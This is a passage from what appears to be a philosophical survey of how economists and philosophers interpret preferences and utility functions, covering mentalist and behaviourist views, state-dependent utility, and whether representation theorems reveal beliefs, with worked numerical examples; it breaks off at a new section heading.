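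Hausman defines preferences as comparative, subjective and total. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, whereas someone can want both tea and coffee without ranking them. They are subjective because they rank alternatives as the agent understands them. They are total because they include everything that influences her choice apart from her beliefs and the constraints she faces. If her ranking left out her moral commitments, she would sometimes choose against it, and her preferences would no longer determine her choices.

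A total evaluation doesn't have to be careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim. It doesn't have to be selfish either. In one of Hausman's examples, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win the Senate, though she is rightly convinced that the result won't affect her own interests.

Hausman thinks economists need preferences over outcomes people can't choose in order to predict anything interesting. How someone voted between candidates P and Q helps us predict her vote between R and S only if we can infer from it something about the policies and personalities she likes. She can't choose who wins the election, but her preference about who wins explains her vote. If we knew only her preferences among the acts open to her, we could explain each act only by saying that she preferred it to the others.

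The philosopher Erik Angner objected in 2018 that this account commits economists to an implausible theory of how people form preferences. Ranking everything by weighing all the relevant considerations would take an enormous amount of thought, and Angner argues that cognitive science has more or less refuted the idea that people do it. Economists' own models of how preferences form and change don't include such weighing either. The economists who built the standard theory after the Second World War refused to say where preferences came from. Angner concludes that economists should do without any definition of preference, including Hausman's.

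Hausman replies that Angner has misread him, though he admits that some of his wording invited the misreading. His claim was that people would need to do all this weighing to have a complete and transitive ranking of everything, and he thinks nobody has one. Economists idealise when they attribute such rankings to people. The idealisation is reasonable for someone comparing the few cars on her shortlist, and economists don't need to explain how she came to rank them. Hausman also thinks the post-war economists' work required them to treat preferences as subjective, whatever they said about it.

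This answers Angner, but it leaves an "evaluation" with very little content. Hausman now says it is only a ranking that influences choices, and that the word implies nothing about where the ranking came from or how complex it is. Beck even suggests reading Hausman's preferences as any process that selects between two options by taking all the relevant factors into account, which is close to a disposition.

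Hausman's account escapes the argument from causality, since the diner ranks the vegetarian dish above the others before she orders it. But her preference does little to explain her order. It is a total evaluation, which includes everything that moves her, so it is almost true by definition that she will order what she prefers if she knows what is on offer.

### Preferences as unobservable causes

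Unlike Hausman, who starts from the axioms of economics, Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, start from how other sciences treat things they can't observe. They compare preferences to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which are real even though physicists can only detect them indirectly.

They are functionalists, which means they identify mental states by the role these play for the agent. Beliefs represent the world and preferences motivate action. In their example, Franz goes to Starbucks for a cappuccino because he prefers to drink coffee and believes there is some at Starbucks and none in his office. Whatever in Franz combines with that belief to make him go is his preference, regardless of what it is made of or where in his brain it is.

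Dietrich and List direct much of their argument at Gul and Pesendorfer, who held that choices are the only evidence economists should use and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They reply that a theory can be about something other than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. So even if choices were the only evidence of preferences, preferences could still be something other than choices.

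They also see no reason why choices should always be the only evidence. Physicists once had no way of detecting the Higgs boson, and later they found one. As early as 1955, the economist John Harsanyi wrote that we can judge people's utilities from their expressions of satisfaction as well as from their choices.

Linguistics went through a similar dispute. Behaviourists treated children learning to speak as systems that respond to stimuli. But children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that they would make if they were learning by random trial and error. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition take this as evidence of innate structures in the mind that no one can observe directly. Dietrich and List don't think this makes psychology a branch of brain science, and they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decision theory to neuroscience.

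This defeats a bad argument for behaviourism, but it doesn't show that people have preferences of the kind economists describe. Physicists believe in electrons because very different experiments give consistent results about their properties. To make a similar case for preferences, we would want a person's choices, reports and feelings to match. They don't always match. In Healy's experiment, nearly half of the people who cooperated went against what they had reported.

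Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, asks what functionalists add to a description of how someone would choose. In his example, a woman has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card in a deck is a diamond.

| Option | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Aerosmith for certain | 100 |
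| Beyoncé if the card is a diamond, otherwise Aerosmith | 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95 |
| Aerosmith if the card is a diamond, otherwise Beyoncé | 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85 |
| Beyoncé for certain | 80 |

The model predicts that she will never choose an option when one ranked higher in the table is available. If she learned that 70 of the 100 cards were diamonds, the two middle options would swap places. If she had grown up among Beyoncé fans and liked Beyoncé more than Aerosmith, the whole order might reverse. A behaviourist can accept all these predictions as statements about what she would choose in different circumstances.

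A functionalist adds that her circumstances affect her choices through internal states that play the roles of utility and probability. But Clarke points out that information and upbringing can only affect her choices through something inside her. The behaviourist's predictions therefore already imply intermediate internal states, which we can sort into groups, calling one group "a utility of 100 for Aerosmith". The functionalist's only further claim is that these groups are genuine features of her and not arbitrary collections like "red solid or blue liquid".

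Clarke thinks this leaves functionalists with a dilemma. If any grouping will do, their view adds nothing to the behaviourist's. They could instead require, for example, that the states in a group all belong to one region of the brain. But then an economist who uses a model would be making a risky claim about anatomy, which functionalists wanted to avoid.

Functionalists could probably take a middle position by requiring the same state to explain more than choices. If the woman's utility for Aerosmith also explains her smile when the song comes on and her disappointment when it doesn't, we have some reason to regard it as a single thing, wherever it is in her brain. Clarke could treat smiles as one more output of a disposition, but then the disposition would no longer be just a pattern of choice.

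Clarke also argues that functionalism implies that people's preferences are implausibly changeable. If a voter's utilities are genuine features of her, they could in principle be different. Clarke infers that some intervention could make her rank the parties in any order, such as centrists first, neo-Nazis second and social democrats last. This doesn't seem to follow, because a person's height is also a genuine feature that could have been different, yet nobody could have been 50 metres tall.

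### Preferences as dispositions

Guala thinks preferences are neither choices nor, in general, mental states. He calls them belief-dependent dispositions, a phrase he takes from Hausman. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and it has this disposition even while it is dry. Guala writes the general form roughly like this:

circumstances [+ causal basis] → behaviour

For preferences, the circumstances include what the agent believes. The causal basis is whatever connects the circumstances to the behaviour. It is in brackets because we can attribute a disposition without knowing its causal basis.

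In Guala's example, Tony once felt ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he had a gut reaction. The second time, he remembered the food poisoning and decided against it. By the third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking about it. The causes differed, but in each case we can correctly say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

This gives Guala an answer to the argument from causality. Tony's disposition isn't the same thing as any of his refusals, and he has it even when nobody is offering him pizza. But the disposition doesn't explain much. Guala mentions Molière's joke in which opium is said to put people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. Knowing Tony's preference doesn't help us understand how his illness led him to refuse the pizza, but it does help us predict what he'll do the next time he sees a menu,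 just as we know to handle a vase with care if we know it's fragile.

On Guala's view, preferences explain behaviour and psychology often explains the preferences. Suppose someone is comparing three cars and always picks whichever of two is better in more respects:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

A person might choose between two options by picking the one that is better on more qualities. If X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, her preferences are circular. The explanation is psychological, since her rule saves her the effort of weighing the three qualities against each other. A committee that decides by majority vote can have the same circular preferences because of its voting rules, so Guala doesn't think psychology explains preferences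 in general.

He finds the same distinction in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. Utility in the theory depends on gains and losses relative to a reference point, and falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. The utility curve describes how people are disposed to choose. Kahneman and Tversky explain its shape separately, with a psychological account of how people simplify a gamble before evaluating it.

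Functionalists could accept nearly all of this and say that such dispositions are what they mean by mental states. Guala concedes that his disagreement with them is partly about words. But he thinks their definition doesn't help settle what economists are arguing about, which is whether to use the findings and methods of psychology. Behavioural economists want to study the mind's inner workings, whereas functionalists wanted to understand the mind without doing so.

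Hausman now accepts part of Guala's argument. He says that his account covers only human preferences, and that other agents can have preferences with quite different causes. The two still disagree about whether a person's preferences are states of mind.

### Coffee, tea and very detailed preferences

Thoma denies that they are, and her main example is a woman who prefers the taste of coffee but thinks it would make her nervous before a meeting. The woman therefore chooses coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. If we describe her options as just "coffee" and "tea", these choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. To represent her as consistent, we have to distinguish drinking coffee on an ordinary day from drinking it before a meeting, and do the same for tea.

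Her choice may also depend on whether she is running late or whether there will be enough coffee left for her flatmate, so more distinctions will follow. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and two choices in each give 2,048 options to rank.

Her desires seem much simpler than that. Suppose we give coffee 2 points for its taste, and give tea 3 points for keeping her calm before a meeting:

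| | Coffee | Tea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 2 | 0 |
| Important meeting | 2 | 3 |

Two desires are enough to explain her choices in both situations, and a few more might explain her choices in thousands. She doesn't need any attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I'm not late and there is enough left for my flatmate".

Thoma uses this against both kinds of mentalist. Functionalists say that preferences play the role desires play in everyday explanations, but the desires in those explanations are simple ones, such as wanting the taste of coffee. Other mentalists say that preferences are judgements people reach when they weigh things up. Thoma finds little evidence, from psychology or introspection, that people usually form such detailed judgements before they choose. On the ordinary day, the woman may just think she likes coffee.

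Thoma concludes that a decision model should describe only what the woman would choose. The description is still useful for understanding her, because it shows which features of her situation affect her choices, and we can work out her simpler desires from that.

Hausman accepts that nobody has preferences detailed enough to be independent of every circumstance, but regards the assumption that people do as another idealisation. To explain why the woman switched to tea, we only need to distinguish days with important meetings from other days. He adds that behaviourists face the same problem, because she has only drunk coffee one day and tea the next. They will be just as surprised when she has a sore throat and drinks tea on a quiet morning.

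This is true of the choices we have observed, but Thoma also counts hypothetical ones. There may well be a fact about what the woman would drink if she had a sore throat, even if neither she nor anyone else has thought about it. It is less obvious that there is already a fact about how she would evaluate the two drinks. Preferences in Thoma's sense can therefore be more detailed than preferences in Hausman's, but an economist who has only seen a few breakfasts knows very little about them.

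Beck questions the assumption that everyday psychology determines what role a preference plays. Many functionalists use scientific theories to define mental states, so they could use economic theory to define preferences. The woman's preference would then be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. That mechanism can respond to many circumstances she isn't aware of, and parts of it can stay inactive on a quiet day.

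Thoma anticipated this reply. She says that calling the whole mechanism a preference explains nothing, so we may as well use the simpler behavioural interpretation. Beck answers that this objection applies equally to a preference the woman had formed consciously, since "she chose coffee because she judged it better overall" is hardly more informative about a single choice. He thinks either kind of preference becomes informative only when it covers many choices.

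Beck has shown that mentalists can keep detailed preferences. But many mentalists liked decision theory because it seemed to give people's reasons as well as the causes of their behaviour, and Beck's mechanism gives only the causes. The woman could tell us that she wanted to stay calm, but not about a mechanism covering 2,048 options, most of which she has never considered. If we want her reasons, Thoma seems right that we have to look at the simpler desires.

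### Describing people and advising them

Thoma and Beck are arguing about how to explain what people do, but decision theory is also used to say what people ought to do. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that these two uses need different interpretations. He holds that we should be mentalists when we describe people, but that we need the behavioural interpretation when we say how they should choose.

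His question is slightly different from Thoma's. He uses "behaviouristic interpretation" for the view that utilities and degrees of belief merely represent an agent's preferences. Someone could accept this view and still think that preferences are states of mind.

The argument for mentalism in descriptions is the one we started with, that if Ana's utilities only summarise her preferences, they can't be among the causes of what she does. For norms, mentalists have difficulty justifying the advice to maximise expected utility. Suppose utility measures how strongly Ana desires each drink, and the strengths are 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for milk. As before, she is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of tea and a 1/4 chance of milk. The lottery's expected strength of desire is 0.75, so the advice implies that she should prefer it to coffee.

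Yet Ana's preferences may satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, in which case the utility function from their theorem gives coffee 0.75. The theorem doesn't imply that she ought to maximise the average strength of her desires, so anyone who thinks she should take the lottery needs a separate argument.

On the behaviouristic interpretation, 0.75 is simply coffee's utility, and the advice is only that Ana should have preferences that satisfy the axioms. We can defend this advice directly, for example by pointing out that people with circular preferences can lose money.

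Dietrich and List welcome Okasha's conclusion about descriptions, but find his conclusion about norms more provocative. José Luis Bermúdez's position in *Decision Theory and Rationality* is further from Okasha's. According to a review of the book, he argues that decision theory has too little normative force if utility only measures preference and choice always reveals preference. The theory could then tell someone to be consistent, but it couldn't restrict what she chooses in a new situation. For instance, if Ana has never been offered hot chocolate, whichever drink she picks will count as the one she prefers.

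Okasha and Bermúdez may both be right. Advising Ana to be consistent is easier to defend, but it leaves her free to choose almost anything from a new menu. Advising her to serve her strongest desires would be more useful, but the representation theorems don't support it.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Clarke argues that we can't say whether economists should study psychology until we have said what economics is for. He compares this to asking why a politician caught Covid-19. A microbiologist would explain how the virus attacks cells, an epidemiologist would trace who passed it on, and a sociologist might ask why he took so few precautions. They could agree on every fact and still give different explanations, because they are interested in different causes.

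Economists' aims also affect what counts as evidence. Suppose the woman who expected to hear Aerosmith says that she wasn't disappointed when the song didn't play. If economists want to know how her utilities affect her feelings, her report is directly relevant. If they only want to predict her choices, they first have to show that people who report no disappointment choose differently.

Several of the disputes about preferences look different once we separate facts from aims:

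| Question | What kind of question it is |
| --- | --- |
| Do people usually form detailed preferences before they choose? | Factual: psychologists can study how people deliberate |
| Do the same choices have different causes in different people? | Factual, and the answer may vary from one kind of choice to another |
| Should a model explain one person's choice or a pattern across a population? | About the purpose of the model |
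| Should one theory of choice cover people, animals and committees? | Mostly about purpose, though it also depends on how much they have in common |
| Is a disposition that works through someone's brain a mental state? | Mostly about how to use the word "mental" |

The argument from causality combines two of these kinds of question. It is a fact that a record of Ana's past choices doesn't cause her next one. Whether an economist needs to know what does cause it depends on the economist's purpose.

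An economist who wants only to predict choices may still need to know what causes them. If a restaurant wants to sell Tony a pepperoni pizza, it needs to know why he is disposed to refuse. If he refuses out of habit, a free slice might change his mind. If he refuses because he remembers being ill after eating one, it might work better to tell him that the restaurant has a new supplier.

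## If a utility function fits someone's preferences, does that person have those beliefs and values?

Two people can have the same preferences, down to how they rank every gamble, and still differ in what they believe or value, just as they can refuse the same pizza for different reasons. If someone's preferences meet Savage's conditions, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this doesn't show she has the beliefs and values in that representation, since we can also represent a cash machine as a bank teller who never gets tired.

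### Leonard and Maurice

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, compares two people with identical preferences. Leonard's degrees of belief run from 0 to 1 and obey the laws of probability, and he maximises expected utility. Maurice has degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10.

We can work out Maurice's scale from its endpoints. Suppose his degree of belief b rises in a straight line with Leonard's probability p, so that b = αp + β. When Leonard's number is 0, Maurice's is 1, so β = 1. When Leonard's is 1, Maurice's is 10, so α = 9. Therefore b = 9p + 1. For a fair die, this gives:

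| Result of the roll | Leonard | Maurice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A seven | 0 | 1 |
| A six | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| A five or a six | 1/3 | 4 |
| Any number from one to six | 1 | 10 |

Maurice's numbers break the laws of probability. Leonard's degree of belief in "a five or a six" is the sum of his degrees of belief in each. Maurice has 2.5 for each and 4 for "a five or a six", so he has to add the two numbers and subtract 1 to get 4.

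He can't use Leonard's rule for gambles either. Take a sure prize with a utility of 1.5. If he multiplied this by his belief in "any number from one to six", he would get 15. If he went through the six faces one at a time and added up the results, he would get 6 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 22.5. His own rule, as set out in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, subtracts each outcome's utility after multiplying:

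value(act) = Σ [b(E) × u(outcome in E) − u(outcome in E)]

The sum covers a set of events E, exactly one of which will happen. Because b − 1 = 9p, each term equals 9p(E) × u(outcome in E), and the total is nine times Leonard's expected utility. The sure prize now gets 13.5 however Maurice divides up the possibilities. A bet worth 12 on a six and 0 otherwise gets 2.5 × 12 − 12 = 18. Leonard's expected utilities are 1.5 for the prize and 2 for the bet, so both men prefer the bet. They will also agree about every other pair of gambles.

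Zynda concludes that preferences that satisfy Savage's conditions are also consistent with degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, unless we assume that the person maximises expected utility. This is a problem for the argument that our beliefs should obey those laws because our preferences should satisfy Savage's conditions. David Christensen tried to repair the argument by adding a norm that you ought to prefer a prize to depend on whichever of two propositions you are more confident of. But Maurice and Leonard both obey this norm, and Meacham and Weisberg point out that anyone whose degrees of belief put propositions in the same order would too.

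### When a prize is worth more in one state than another

Two people with the same preferences can disagree about the world.

Ruth thinks there is an even chance that her employer will go out of business this year. Any prize would be worth twice as much to her if it did, because she would have no salary. Paul works for the same firm. He thinks the chance of failure is 2/3, but his family is rich, so a prize is worth the same to him either way. Now consider a bet that pays x if the firm survives and y if it fails. Ruth's expected utility is

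½·u(x) + ½·2u(y) = ½·u(x) + u(y) = 3/2 · [⅓·u(x) + ⅔·u(y)]

The expression in square brackets is Paul's expected utility. Multiplying it by 3/2 doesn't change the order, so Ruth ranks all such bets as Paul does. If we offer each of them a prize and let them choose whether to receive it if the firm survives or if it fails, both will bet on failure. Under Savage's method, this choice means that they think failure is more likely. The method assigns both of them a probability of 1/3 for survival and 2/3 for failure, which is correct for Paul but not for Ruth.

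Savage's conditions require Ruth to rank prizes the same way whether the firm survives or fails. She does, so the conditions don't exclude her. They exclude someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains and the reverse if it doesn't.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains how far it goes. Suppose probabilities p and a utility function u fit someone's preferences, and p gives every state some chance. Choose any other probabilities q that also give every state some chance, and multiply the utility of each outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s). Every act keeps the expected utility it had before. All of these descriptions, for instance, fit Ruth's bets:

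| Probability of survival and of failure | Relative value of a prize in each case | Probability × value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 and 1 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 9/10 and 1/10 | 1 and 18 | 0.9 and 1.8 |
| 1/10 and 9/10 | 9 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.8 |

Only the ratio in the last column affects how someone bets, and it is always 1 to 2. A person with probabilities of 9/10 and 1/10 is nearly sure that the firm will survive, but she bets on failure because she would be desperate for money if the firm failed.

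Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane described a version in 1990 in which it isn't obvious which prizes have a constant value. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if some event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. A woman is indifferent between $10 if the event happens and $10 if it doesn't. An observer who applies Savage's method and assumes that dollars have a constant value might conclude that she thinks the chances are even. But €10 will be worth $10 if the event happens and $20 if it doesn't. If she values small sums in proportion to their worth in dollars, she will need €20 if the event happens to match €10 if it doesn't. A second observer who applies the method just as correctly, but assumes that euros have a constant value, will conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/3.

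Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only if we assume constant utility. The economist Edi Karni, in a passage Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a convention that "is not implied by the axioms".

The convention is often harmless. Few people value money more when a coin lands heads, so their bets on a coin are probably a good guide to how likely they think heads is. Ramsey's method of measuring belief relied on an event like this, one the person doesn't care about for its own sake. But we know from general experience that few people care how a coin lands for its own sake, and their bets on the coin can't confirm it. Baccelli argues that assuming such an event exists comes close to assuming the problem is already solved.

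### Recovering beliefs with more information

Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 how to separate someone like Ruth from someone like Paul. According to Wakker's *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987), their method requires us to know what the person would prefer given a hypothetical set of probabilities. We could ask Ruth how she would bet if she knew the chance of failure was exactly 1/2. A prize on failure would still count twice as much for her as one on survival, and since the chances are equal by stipulation, this must be due to her values. Her real bets show the same ratio, so she must really believe the chances are even. Paul would be indifferent in the hypothetical case. However, neither of them is in that situation, so we have to rely on what they tell us.

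Robert Nau thinks we should accept this and treat beliefs as basic, with people's own reports as the evidence for them. The economist Jacques Drèze instead looked for an answer in the choices of people who can influence which state occurs. For instance, Ruth might be able to make failure less likely by working harder, and how hard she works could depend on which bet she holds. Her probabilities would then vary with the bet.

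Baccelli argues that Drèze's approach works, given some further assumptions, because the probabilities vary, and that they can vary even for someone who has no influence over events. For example, a cautious person might have several probability functions in mind and judge each act by whichever makes it look worst. Say she has two, (½, ½) and (⅘, ⅕). To build a rival description of her, we would have to multiply all her probabilities for one state by some number a, and all those for the other state by some number b, then adjust her utilities to compensate. Each new pair of probabilities must still add up to 1:

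½a + ½b = 1

⅘a + ⅕b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no rival. But an ordinary expected utility maximiser has only one pair of probabilities, which gives one equation with infinitely many solutions.

So choices can reveal the beliefs of some people who don't maximise expected utility, but not the beliefs of people who do. Even the positive result assumes that a prize's value in a given state doesn't depend on which act produced it. A set of probabilities inferred this way may reflect the person's caution as well as her beliefs. Baccelli regards the lack of a simpler answer to whether choices reveal beliefs as a failure of the revealed preference method.

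### Different minds or different scales?

Someone could reply that Leonard and Maurice don't really differ. As Schwarz puts it in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, there are no little numbers written in a chunk of iron, so we choose a unit for its mass. Perhaps 1/6 and 2.5 are likewise two ways of recording the same degree of confidence.

Alan Hájek objected that Maurice's numbers must be a genuine rival to Leonard's because they don't satisfy the axioms of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* answers that this follows only if there is a single correct way to put numbers on confidence. Nobody thinks there is a single correct way to put numbers on length. We normally measure length so that we add the numbers when we join two rods end to end, but we could use a scale on which we multiply them, as long as we rewrote the physical laws that mention length. Maurice's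 odd rule for gambles is like one of those rewritten laws.

The same paper proposes a test for when two descriptions of a person amount to the same thing. We must be able to translate beliefs into beliefs and utilities into utilities, separately and one number at a time, without changing the resulting preferences. Leonard's beliefs translate into Maurice's by the formula b = 9p + 1, and his utilities stay the same. Paul's description doesn't translate into Ruth's, because we would have to turn his single utility for a given prize into two different numbers, depending on whether the firm fails. The paper concludes that cases like Maurice's involve only a change of scale, while cases like Ruth's involve a different psychology. This seems right, since Ruth and Paul would disagree if they discussed the firm's prospects.

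Zynda considered a more sweeping reply, that only what all the fitting descriptions have in common is real. On this view, a person can be more confident of one thing than another, but there is no fact about how much more. Leonard and Maurice, for example, both think a five or a six is likelier than a six, but the numbers for their degrees of belief differ. Meacham and Weisberg think this view leaves out facts we need to explain what people do. People can choose immediately between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien takes a bit longer, presumably because those two degrees of belief are closer together. On Zynda's proposal, we also couldn't say that Paul is more confident than Ruth that the firm will fail, which is the obvious explanation for why he says it will and she doesn't.

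If we applied Zynda's rule to state-dependent utilities as well, even less would remain. Some descriptions that fit Ruth's bets make failure likelier than survival and others don't, so the descriptions don't even share an order of likelihood.

When several descriptions fit someone's preferences, simplicity can be a good reason to use one of them, but it doesn't make that description true of the person. If Leonard and Maurice differ only in scale, we can reasonably use Leonard's rule because it has no subtraction in it. Paul's utilities are also simpler than Ruth's, since they don't vary with the state, but that doesn't justify attributing his beliefs to her. Losing a salary is an ordinary reason for money to matter more, and the simpler description is false of Ruth because it leaves this out.

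### Can the theorem define belief and desire?

All this assumes that Ruth's beliefs can differ from the ones the theorem assigns to her. A bolder response is that a person's degrees of belief and utilities just are whatever the theorem assigns to her.

In Meacham and Weisberg's best-known example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, so his preferences satisfy Savage's conditions. A blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He is confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, because his preferences haven't changed.

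One could object that this is impossible, since beliefs and desires are whatever produces our preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that that premise is a further claim about the mind that the theorem doesn't establish. The story is easier to accept if Holmes has also started to feel like Moriarty and is disappointed each time Adler escapes.

They then ask whether the claim that we can learn people's beliefs and utilities from the theorem is meant as a fact or as a definition. As a factual claim, it conflicts with the evidence. In experiments, people reliably make choices like the ones in Allais's example, which fit no utility function. Some people drive three extra miles to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, though the extra petrol they burn costs more than they save. Many will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by crediting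 them with a passion for bargains. But if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, it is only what remains of a preference after we subtract belief.

Meacham and Weisberg reject the defence that Savage's theorem is approximately right about us, because prospect theory and several other models are no more complicated in kind and predict choices better. They also object to the weaker claim that the theorem would describe our minds correctly if our preferences satisfied Savage's conditions, since we have never met anyone whose preferences do. They compare this to claiming that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. For all we know, we would have those desires and enormous willpower, or be close friends with every sentient being.

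Suppose we define "degree of belief" as the number that Savage's theorem supplies. This definition can't be false, but it may fail to capture what we were interested in. Under it, most people have no degrees of belief, because their preferences violate Savage's conditions. Anyone who does have them maximises expected utility by definition, so nobody can disobey the advice to maximise it.

Okasha avoided this last problem by treating the advice as a demand that our preferences satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg describe a case that tests how much this demands. Given his beliefs and desires, Jones would do best to drink the aged whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. He still satisfies the axioms if his preferences as a whole are those of some possible puritan. Okasha could accept this result. But anyone who thinks Jones has made a mistake needs evidence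 of his beliefs and desires other than his preferences.

An economist who uses the two functions only to summarise choices can ignore all this, but shouldn't report the probabilities as people's beliefs.

### Beliefs as the best interpretation of behaviour

David Lewis and Donald Davidson held that someone's beliefs and desires are, roughly, the ones that make best sense of what she does. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, call this view interpretationism. They explain it with an imaginary interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla but nothing about what she believes, wants or means.

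Lewis's interpreter works out Karla's preferences from her behaviour and then uses a representation theorem to derive her beliefs and desires. Davidson's interpreter starts with her preferences about which sentences of her language are true, before knowing what the sentences mean, and uses a similar theorem to find out which ones she thinks are true. Both also follow a principle of charity. Davidson's translates Karla's sentences so that as many as possible of those she accepts are true, while Lewis's attributes to her beliefs that are reasonable given her evidence.

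If having certain beliefs just is being interpretable in this way, Karla can't satisfy the theorem's conditions while having different beliefs from the ones it assigns her. Holmes presumably can't have Moriarty's beliefs and desires either, if he is still disposed to act like Holmes.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that no existing theorem can do this, because each fails at least one of three requirements. A theorem would have to single out one correct interpretation, apply to ordinary people, and need no information except physical facts about Karla.

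Lewis and Davidson both relied on Jeffrey's theory, in which preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and desirability. Desirability is measured on a scale where something certain to be true has a value of 0. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example uses two propositions. One is that it will snow in London next December and Karla will have a successful career. The other replaces London with Copenhagen.

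| | Karla's real probability × desirability | A rival interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London and success | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Copenhagen and success | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

To get the rival interpretation, we multiply every proposition's probability by 1 plus half its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same amount. The new probabilities still obey the laws of probability and all of Karla's preferences stay the same, provided that no proposition has a desirability of −2 or lower. But Karla really thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely, whereas on the rival interpretation she thinks the London one is. We can't tell from her preferences which interpretation is correct, and neither is simpler.

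This ambiguity would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Karla. But it would be strange if only people with limitless desires could have definite beliefs.

Savage's theorem avoids the ambiguity, apart from the problem about Ruth, by requiring preferences that ordinary people don't have. For each consequence, Savage required an act that produces it in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that his theory needs only two such acts. Even two are too many for Karla if she thinks a meteorite might kill everyone. She would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. The interpreter could never offer her such an act, and she would probably consider it impossible.

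Other theorists have added information to Jeffrey's theory that the interpreter can't get. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident of, but those are what the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can let her choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would show how she ranks the two conditionals.

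Davidson thought that any remaining ambiguity would be harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison fits Leonard and Maurice but not Karla, because the two interpretations of her differ on which proposition she thinks more likely. Lewis held that if serious ambiguity remains, we must not have found all the constraints yet. His principle of charity seems the obvious source of more. By that principle, if Karla has read that Copenhagen gets more snow than London, she probably believes it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would already have to know how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed beforehand to apply the principle.

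That objection seems a little hasty. An interpreter could work out Karla's beliefs and desires together, by looking for the set that best fits both her behaviour and what she has seen and heard. But nobody has shown that only one set would fit best. This approach would also mean that her preferences alone don't determine what she believes, so interpretationists would have to stop relying on the representation theorem to identify her beliefs.

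### Starting from beliefs and values

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) takes a person's probabilities and utilities as given and derives what she ought to prefer, rather than the reverse. Part of the motivation is that many philosophers think beliefs should aim at truth, whereas the usual approach bases the rules for belief on its role in guiding action.

Easwaran doesn't simply assume that people should maximise expected utility. The theory starts with a limited principle of dominance, which is roughly that we should prefer an act that turns out better whatever happens. It then adds principles about when we should be indifferent. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcomes of three acts, with these utilities:

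| Act | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

We can't use dominance to choose between A and B directly, because B is better on heads. But B and C have the same two utilities the other way round, and heads and tails are equally likely, so we should be indifferent between B and C. A is better than C on both heads and tails, so we should prefer A to C, and therefore to B. A also has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but we didn't have to calculate an average to reach this conclusion.

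With enough principles of this kind, Easwaran recovers all the preferences that expected utility theory requires, and some others. His theory can leave two options unranked, such as life in the army and life in the priesthood for someone strongly drawn to both in different ways. Someone who rejects one of the principles because of a case like Allais's can replace it and keep the earlier ones. Axiomatic theories assume that preferences should be consistent, whereas Easwaran proves that the preferences required at each stage don't conflict.

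On this approach, Jones does something wrong when he pours away the whisky, because his own beliefs and desires favour drinking it. Ruth and Paul should both bet on the firm failing, but for different reasons. We can't work out from the theory who has which reason. To find out, we would have to ask them how they think the firm is doing and how they would manage without a salary.

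## What can a utility function wrongly say about a person?

Ruth and Paul made the same bets but had different beliefs. People with the same utility function can also differ in how much they enjoy money, why they help others, and whether they compared their options at all. Further evidence can often show which description is right, but the kind of evidence needed depends on the mistake.

### Strength of feeling

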